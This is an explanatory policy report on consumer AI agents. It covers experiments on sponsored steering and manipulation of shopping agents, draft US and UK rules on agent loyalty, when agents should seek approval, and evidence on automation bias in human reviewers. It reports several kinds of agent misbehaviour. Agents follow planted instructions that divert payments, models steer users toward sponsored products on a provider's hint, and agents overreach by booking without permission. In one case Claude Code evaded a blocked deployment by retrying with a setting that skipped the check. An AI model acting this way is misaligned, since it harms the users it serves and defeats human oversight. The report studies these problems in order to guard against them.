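Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business.

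These two experiments mostly measure competence, because no provider had a stake in what the agents bought. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives.

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested loyalty more closely in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) by adding a mild hint about sponsorship to the system prompt, the instructions a provider gives the model before the user's request. Most of the 23 models then recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time.

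The sponsored label on a web page and the sponsorship hint in the system prompt had opposite effects. The tests differed in other ways, but this is probably because models treat the label as information about a product and the provider's hint as guidance on what to do. If so, a model that gives less weight to advertisements still does little to protect users from the company that writes its instructions.

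Maier and colleagues also found that a simple request can protect users. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Anyone shopping with a chatbot can do this, but it helps less when they don't know there is a conflict of interest, or when the options in the table all come from one paying site.

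Evidence on whether steering harms people is mixed. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. An AI system that actively promoted sponsored eBooks in conversation got many more people to choose them than traditional search placement did. But when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. One reason may be that the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. Real sponsors are not chosen at random, and a seller that pays a large commission has to recover the money.

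All of these experiments predate the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better on some measures. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, older models often broke simple instructions about budget, colour or brand, while the latest models almost never did but still preferred certain positions. The flight experiment depended on whether a model follows its provider's hints, which greater capability would not necessarily change. Most studies also test models directly rather than the products consumers use, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes, so they can't show what any provider has told its agent to favour.

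### Existing law in the United Kingdom

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, warned in *Agentic AI and consumers* that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". Providers could steer people towards more profitable products that suit them less well, and personalisation could make this harder to notice. The CMA also worries about lock-in. If people can't take their data and the agent's memory of their preferences elsewhere, they can't easily leave a provider that treats them badly.

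The CMA also sees large benefits. Switching suppliers, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints take time and effort, which is hardest on households with little of either to spare. An agent that did these jobs faithfully could help people who now overpay because they never switch.

In the CMA's view, existing consumer law already covers much of the problem. Businesses must not mislead, manipulate or put undue pressure on consumers, whether through staff, software or website design. An agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is therefore likely to break the law. In its guidance, the CMA asks businesses to train agents to respect consumers' rights, to monitor the agents' performance with regular human oversight, and to fix problems quickly.

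This approach has the advantage of applying now, without a new definition of an agent. But a ban on harmful steering is less demanding than a duty of loyalty. Suppose the insurance agent had found two policies with the same flood cover and recommended the one that pays a commission and costs £12 a year more. If it described both accurately, a regulator might struggle to show that it misled or manipulated anyone, but the commission itself would be a problem under a duty of loyalty.

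### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no other sponsor listed. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it soon afterwards. The Office of Senator Mark Warner gives the reasoning in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which says that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must by law put another person's interests first.

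Davis Wright Tremaine describe the introduced bill as having the same main duties as the June draft, which sets them out as follows:

| Subject | Rule in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Registration | Providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents use a large platform's interface. The FTC can remove providers that breach their duties. |
| Self-dealing | An agent may not handle a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. |
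| Data | An agent may use personal data only as the delegated service reasonably requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. |
| Care | An agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. |
| Records | An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and let the user see them on request. |
| Waiver | No contract, terms of service or user consent can remove or weaken these duties. |
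| Platform access | Platforms with over 50 million US customers or subscribers must let registered agents act on the same terms as the user. |

The rule on platform access supports the duty of loyalty. If a large retailer could shut out independent agents, its customers would have to use the retailer's own assistant, however loyal another company's agent might be. Under the draft, a platform can still refuse an agent for security reasons, but it has to report the refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider can appeal.

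*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues against applying one access rule to every platform. It uses Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity to show that a shopping agent can save users effort while creating operational and commercial risks for the platform. On a social network such as WeChat, an agent also handles information about the user's friends, who never agreed to it. The draft partly addresses this by letting the FTC set special terms for different commercial settings.

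The self-dealing rule prohibits handling a user's affairs in a way that benefits the "custodial user agent", but the draft defines that agent as software, and any commissions would go to its provider. A court would probably read the rule as covering the provider, or rely on the user's reasonable expectations instead, but naming the provider in the rule would be safer.

The same rule applies only when the benefit comes at the user's expense. Choosing the $95 running shoes would break it, but if both shops charged $80, choosing the one that paid a commission probably would not. Traditional agency law is stricter, because an agent generally needs the principal's informed consent before taking a payment from the other side, even if the principal loses nothing. The draft's version is easier for businesses to follow, but someone has to prove that the user did worse, which is often the hardest part.

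The bill also has a large gap. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. OpenAI's Operator bought the eggs this way. If the bill doesn't cover such agents, a provider could avoid registration by having its agent click through the ordinary website.

### Whether providers should be fiduciaries

*Designing Loyalty* (2026), from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, argues that the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. The argument holds only if an agent has discretion over something important, the user can't easily check how the agent uses that discretion, the provider has reasons to exploit this, the right company can bear the duty, and the duty would change what companies do.

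An agent's discretion depends on its task. It has little when buying two tickets to a named concert and a lot when choosing a pension or an insurer. This is a better reason to set stricter duties for particular kinds of decisions than to apply one standard to every agent.

Users often can't check an agent's recommendations. The consumer in the insurance case could compare two policies line by line, but wanted an agent so as not to have to. The comparison table that worked well against sponsored flights shows that users can protect themselves, at least when price is the main difference. It would help less in choosing between insurers, where the important differences are in the exclusions.

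Providers have incentives to steer users, but there is little public evidence that they have used agents to do so. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly dropped, as one of the few deployed examples of advertising that steers what users do next. The case for a duty therefore rests mainly on how easy steering would be, and the flight experiment suggests that a hint in the instructions is enough. That seems a reasonable basis for a rule, since the law also imposes duties on trustees before they have done anything wrong.

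Stanford HAI would place the duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that builds a product with it. The duty is easier to justify for the product company. For example, a travel company that takes commissions from hotels knows about them and writes the agent's instructions, while the company that trained the model may not know about the commissions. The company that trained the model could still have a narrower duty, such as training it not to conceal a sponsor from a user who asks.

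"The user's interest" can also be vague. Allouah and colleagues avoided calling any product the right one in their main experiment, because a shopper may reasonably prefer a cheap stapler or a sturdy one. A duty of loyalty sets a clearer standard because it requires the provider to keep its own interests out of the choice, without requiring the agent to find the best product.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet audit loyalty reliably. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* partly answers this by turning each duty into events that a program can check in the agent's log. But its measure of loyalty is narrow, because the agent breaches the duty only if it commits the user to terms worse than the user's limit. If the limit is $100 and the seller would have accepted $80, an agent that agrees to $100 passes, although the benchmark reports the lost savings separately.

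A better audit would keep the products and prices the same and change only who pays the provider. If the agent's choices change more than chance would explain, the payment is affecting them. Wadi and Ma (2026) use a related design in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, varying the party the shopping agent works for. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 700 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a seller's share of purchases from 10% to 15%. An auditor could not put a human broker through the same decision 1,400 times, so in this respect loyalty is easier to audit in software than in people.

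Auditing is difficult because an auditor needs access to the agent that consumers actually use, with the provider's real instructions, and to the provider's contracts with sellers. Models also change quickly. By May 2026, Maier and colleagues could still access only two of the 23 models from the original flight experiment. The AI AGENT Act would allow independent bodies to certify agents and assess them periodically, and certification would create a presumption that the provider complies. Unless those bodies can see payments and instructions, that presumption could protect a disloyal provider.

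Another objection is cost. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription might then lose access to the agents that the CMA hopes will help them. Users can't waive the duties, so even those willing to exchange some data for a free agent couldn't do so.

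This is a real drawback, but loyalty doesn't rule out every free service. A provider could charge all sellers the same commission, which would give it no reason to prefer one over another. It would still earn more when the user buys something. A percentage commission would also give it a reason to favour expensive products, so a flat fee would be safer. The ban on using data for advertising is harder to defend for an agent that orders groceries than for one that reads medical records.

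The last objection is that existing law may be enough. This objection is stronger in the UK, where the CMA has said it will treat harmful steering by an agent like any other unfair practice. Stanford HAI argues that companies currently don't have to disclose their conflicts of interest, so consumers may not notice the harm. Consumer law depends heavily on someone noticing a problem, and the buyer of the $95 shoes has no reason to complain, because the shoes are comfortable and the receipt is correct.

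## Which actions should wait for a human decision

An agent can stay within its instructions, serve only its user, and still do something the user would have stopped. The usual protection is prior approval, where a person decides whether to allow a particular action before it takes effect. The difficulty is choosing which actions are worth asking about.

Whether an action is consequential enough to wait for a human decision depends on how much could be lost, how hard the action is to undo, how much it affects other people, how sensitive the information involved is, and how much doubt there is about what the user wants. An action can rank high on one of these and low on all the others.

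### What makes an action consequential

The price of an action is a poor guide to the loss it can cause. If an agent mistakenly books a $3,000 hotel stay with free cancellation, the user may lose only the few minutes it takes to cancel. Reserving a restaurant table is usually free, but *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes how a reservation left the investor Jason Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee. He had asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table.

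Whether a person can undo an action also depends on when they find out about it. The hotel booking is harmless only if the user notices it before the cancellation deadline. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to be discovered. People may notice everyday mistakes sooner than security incidents, but a 30-day refund period would have expired before discovery in at least half of the recorded incidents.

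Even a message that costs nothing to send can do harm, because the recipient can't unread it. Suppose a user complains to an agent about a friend who keeps cancelling, then asks it to sort out Saturday. If the agent tells the friend not to bother coming, the message could end the friendship. In a similar situation, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows a model to suggest ways to approach a difficult peer but forbids it to message the peer on its own initiative.

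A message can also be risky because of what it contains. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports an example from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. A user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy in another conversation asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should leave out the pregnancy.

Opening a web page can disclose private information. In an example from the 2025 version, a user gives a Social Security number while asking about a tax credit, and the model finds a site with instructions to check eligibility by opening a web address that contains the number. Opening the address would send the number to whoever runs the site. Software that asks the user only before purchases and deletions would open it without asking.

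Uncertainty about what the user wants can justify asking before acting, even when little else is at stake. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a user who once asked ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. The cake is cheap and the order affects nobody else. OpenAI counts both placing the order straight away and flatly refusing as violations of its rules. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

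### A rule for when to ask

A simple way to decide whether an agent should ask first is to compare the loss that asking would prevent with the burden of the interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* the irreversible loss if it is, *d* the chance that the person would catch the error if asked, and *c* the burden of the interruption.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the person stops a share *d* of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the interruption adds *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

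*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The numbers in this table are illustrative guesses, with sentimental value and harm to health converted into dollars.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *d* | *p* × *L* × *d* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying $31 of groceries after a request to find a price | 0.3 | $31 | 0.9 | $8.37 | $0.50 | Ask |
| The same purchase after a request to buy for up to $35 | 0.01 | $31 | 0.9 | $0.28 | $0.50 | Act |
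| Deleting a photo archive that looks like a duplicate | 0.01 | $5,000 | 0.5 | $25 | $0.50 | Ask |
| Renewing a prescription with no new test results | 0.0002 | $20,000 | 0.3 | $1.20 | $3 | Act |
| Renewing it after a worrying kidney test | 0.1 | $20,000 | 0.9 | $1,800 | $3 | Ask |

The two grocery rows describe the same order and differ only in what the user said. With these values of *L*, *d* and *c*, asking the user is worthwhile if the chance that the purchase is unwanted exceeds about 1.8%.

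For the photo archive, asking is worthwhile, but making the deletion reversible protects the family better. A person who sees "Delete 4,000 duplicates?" can't easily check that the photos are duplicates, so asking catches only half of the mistakes and leaves an expected loss of $25. Suppose the agent instead moves the photos to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and the family notices nine in ten mistakes during that time. The expected loss is then $5, with no interruption. Doing both would reduce it to $2.50 if the two checks work independently. OpenAI similarly tells its models to prefer actions they can easily reverse themselves, and to make backups before steps that nobody can reverse.

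The prescription rows show a weakness of the rule. An agent's estimate of *p* is least reliable when the agent has missed something important. In the invented family doctor case, the agent had not read last week's kidney result, so it would have used the low value of *p* and renewed the prescription without asking. A provider can reduce this risk by having ordinary software require approval whenever the record contains a test result that no doctor has reviewed.

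*d* depends on what the request shows. A doctor has little chance of catching the problem if the request shows only "Renew?", but will probably notice it if the kidney result appears beside the question. If *d* is close to zero because the doctor approves everything, the rule favours acting without asking, but the expected loss of *p* × *L* remains. The provider then needs another safeguard, or the agent should not act.

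Needless questions also make useful ones less effective. OpenAI warned in 2025 that too many confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically. If *d* for the photo archive fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of that question would fall from $25 to $5. The cost of an interruption should include its effect on later answers and any harm from waiting, such as water damage from a burst pipe.

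### What the rule leaves out

An agent needs approval for any action clearly outside its authority, however low the value of *p* × *L* × *d*. The rule helps with actions that the user's request arguably covers.

Consent doesn't fit the rule either. Suppose the parent's agent could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether the parent would agree to emergency treatment on a school trip. For a low-risk trip, the rule might let it tick the consent box. But the school wants the parent's decision, and even an accurate prediction is not a decision. In its October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells the model to help users reflect, for example before they send an angry email, without treating a guess about what they will decide as a decision they have made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

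The rule also depends on whose losses the agent counts. After a wrong renewal, the doctor might face a complaint and the patient might lose kidney function, so an agent that counts only the losses of its user, the doctor, would ask too rarely. An agent that also counts the patient's losses might still ask the wrong person, because the doctor can interpret the kidney result but the patient knows whether they are still taking the tablets.

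Adding up everyone's losses creates another problem. Suppose that skipping a question saves 1,000 users 50 cents' worth of time each, and that asking it would have prevented one $400 loss. The total saving is $500, so the rule favours skipping the question. Many users might accept that gamble if the loss would fall on one of them, but it is harder to justify if a neighbour who saves no time would bear the loss.

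Some wrongs cause no measurable loss. If an agent sends a colleague's medical history to the wrong department and nobody opens it, *L* is close to zero, but the agent has still disclosed something it had no right to share. It seems best to use the calculation for the user's own money and time, and standing rules for consent and other people's private information.

### The rules developers publish

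Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an agent should try to settle the limits of a task with the user in one question instead of asking many small ones. In its example, a user who wants to visit London for business tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent proposes limits: non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and all reservations complete within 24 hours. Once the user agrees, the agent can make the bookings without further questions.

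Anything outside those limits needs new approval, even if it seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI also recommends storing the limits in a record with fields such as maximum cost and latest time, so the platform can enforce them.

These rules were strict about side effects such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The 2025 version put the rule limiting side effects at the "root" level, where neither users nor developers could override it. The October 2026 version moved it to the "user" level. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, or that affect other people more than social norms allow.

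Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise most side effects. It seems reasonable for side effects on the user, who can decide what risks to take with their own inbox. It is harder to defend for side effects on other people, because the user's permission doesn't count as theirs. Developers could also override user-level defaults under the 2025 definitions, and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI still forbids the most serious harms at the root level, but a company that builds an agent on its models could apparently switch off the more general protection against side effects.

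OpenAI generally wants its models to refuse an action only when its higher-level rules forbid it. If users are about to make a mistake that mainly affects themselves, the model should warn them and let them decide. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow this order of authority even when some people would disagree with the result.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Good character may help a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but a rule makes it easier for users to know in advance which actions will wait for their decision. OpenAI is also asking its models to use more judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to handle situations their instructions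 don't address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the update's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of several developers' specifications, also describes significant gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. The number of actions that need such rules has also grown. For example, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's web browser with a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

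AuthorizationBench, the overreach benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring whether agents ask when they should. Judging by the reported figures, agents consulted the user in about a third of runs. When an agent overreached, it had first asked the user something only about 7.5% of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure needless questions, so an agent that asked about everything would score well.

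In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) propose testing whether agents recognize irreversible actions and seek confirmation, using tasks that include an irreversible step, such as deleting a file or sending an email. They have not yet run the tests. Their scoring system averages many criteria, so an agent could score zero for both seeking confirmation and awareness of irreversibility and still get 8.75 out of 10 overall. A test of whether an agent is safe to rely on should report those failures separately.

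On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users take responsibility.

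FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* explains that accountability includes defining "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve what the agent does. A clinic could, for instance, require approval for every renewal that follows a new test result and enforce this in ordinary software, so that the decision to ask wouldn't depend on the model's judgement. But checkpoints defined by type of action can't identify which individual requests are ambiguous, so the model still needs to recognise those and ask.

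### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think that certain agents should not exist, even if they reliably ask for human approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users give up more control. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defends a similar position.

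The claim that ceding control increases risk is too general. Handing over a task adds the agent's errors, but it can also remove human errors and delays. For example, a patient whose doctor is on holiday may run out of tablets while a renewal waits for approval. Whether the total risk rises depends on how often the agent is wrong and how many of its errors the doctor would catch. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on how humans are involved.

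Their definition of a fully autonomous agent also excludes most of the agents that people now worry about. An agent that renewed 10,000 prescriptions without anyone reviewing them would not be fully autonomous if it stayed within fixed constraints, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would not protect the patient with the kidney problem.

The case for a ban is much stronger for agents that can actually rewrite their own limits. An agent that can change the code enforcing its spending caps, checkpoints and requests for approval can remove them. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited self-modification and the acquisition of resources unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised them, so the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone should be able to give that permission. A researcher studying such a system in a sealed environment might have a good reason to want it. Providers have no good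 reason to allow self-modification in an agent that switches insurance, renews prescriptions or fills in school forms, because those tasks don't require it.

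## Whether human approval protects people

Asking a person before acting helps only if they would catch a mistake. In the rule for when to ask, *d* is the chance that they would. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through the company's developer interface. Anthropic used its own model to make this estimate, by classifying nearly a million tool calls. The estimate counts actions where a person was present, but some of those people may have been unable to tell a good action from a bad one.

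### What a reviewer needs

To judge an action, a person needs relevant information, enough time to consider it and the competence to understand it. They also need the power to refuse, and a refusal has to stop the action.

A person asked to approve an agent's action may lack the information, time, expertise or freedom to judge it properly. A doctor who sees only "Renew?" doesn't have enough information to decide on a prescription. A doctor with 200 renewals to clear before lunch doesn't have time to check each one, even with the kidney result on the screen. A receptionist using the doctor's login might have plenty of time but couldn't interpret the result. A junior doctor whose manager complains about every delayed renewal is formally allowed to refuse but isn't free to do so in practice.

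A refusal also fails if the agent can reach the same result another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which an automatic check stopped Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, from deploying some code. The agent then tried again with a setting that skipped the check.

Providers control only some of these conditions. A provider decides what a request shows and whether the harness enforces a refusal, but only the clinic can give its doctors time to review requests. Consumers who approve their own purchases are free to refuse, but they may not know how to compare two insurance policies.

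### An experiment with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well 113 US adults without a software background could keep an agent to its task. Each participant supervised the same simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

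One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model had already compared each action with the task, allowed eight and passed ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

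| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with approval of each action remained statistically reliable when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three systems.

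Standing rules did badly mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. But participants didn't know what the agent would propose, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" instead.

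The approval rate under standing rules was high partly because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, which left those more inclined to agree. This can't explain the overall result, because the total includes the blocks under "never" and was still the lowest. The experiment can't show why people approved so much more. Perhaps setting some rules made them feel that the limits were already in place. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three systems, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

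The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three of the 11 required actions. Because the software let a person decide instead of blocking all ten, nearly half of the overreach went ahead.

It's debatable how much of this was a failure of protection. When a user knowingly approves $12 of travel insurance, the agent has permission to buy it, and the user may be glad of the suggestion. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider part of the job. Of the 23 people asked under standing rules, 17 let the agent read their private messages, which is harder to explain. The experiment at least suggests that approval prompts don't keep an agent to its original task, because users readily extend the task when asked.

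The participants also had little reason to be careful. They were supervising a script with none of their own money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The four categories were broad, and more people might have chosen "never" or "allow" if the rules had been more specific. The three systems differed in several ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

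### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 93% of the requests were fine. Researchers can distinguish careful approval from habit only if they know which requests deserved a refusal, as Yan did. In Yan's short session, the people who faced the most prompts were the least likely to approve overreach, so any fatigue probably takes longer than 11 minutes to set in.

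People change how they supervise agents over months of use. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

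Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. The rise in interruptions supports that interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Neither reason shows that users notice overreach. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

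This kind of supervision suits software development, where a programmer can watch the agent work and restore an earlier version of a file, but a doctor can't interrupt a prescription renewal that takes the agent one second.

### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Some of the best experiments on this are in medicine, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known correct one.

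In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and judging whether its cited sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

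Physicians who had been right sometimes gave up their answer when the AI system was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

Still, the result suggests that explanations don't always help when they include a source the reader can check. These physicians looked at the sources, and a source that only appeared to support a wrong answer seems to have made that answer more persuasive.

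Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers first built up the readers' confidence with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a product in clinical use would get wrong.

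Training isn't a reliable protection either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate of automation bias. Medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong judgement after good advice. Time pressure didn't make them switch to a wrong judgement more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

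This 7% is not comparable with the results for convincing citations, because it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the advice was right. By the same measure, physicians in the dermatology study abandoned a right answer in 3% of decisions. This measure indicates how much harm to expect overall, but testing whether a reviewer is a safeguard requires looking only at the cases where the machine was wrong.

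In both the dermatology and tumour studies, the experts formed their own view before they saw the machine's output. Someone approving an agent's action usually sees the proposal first and may never form a separate view, so they probably find it harder to disagree.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

People may also become less competent if they stop practising. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

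Other changes might explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found less because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

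| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the first and last phases. The study could have missed a small loss because it had so few doctors, and some inexperienced doctors performed only a handful of procedures in the last phase. However, the confidence intervals rule out a fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish estimate. The comparison is rough because Pedersen and colleagues measured polyps by size, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas.

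On this evidence, skill loss is a reasonable worry, but nobody has established it as a general effect. Neither study covers doctors who approve an agent's renewals for years and seldom write their own. A clinic could guard against skill loss at little expense by having its doctors handle some renewals without the agent, which would also show whether their own decisions are still sound.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

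Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of what the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 adds that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

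Together, the two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither sets a minimum time for a decision. A clinic with 200 renewals to review before lunch would have to infer from the general wording that reviewing them that quickly isn't effective oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's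 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

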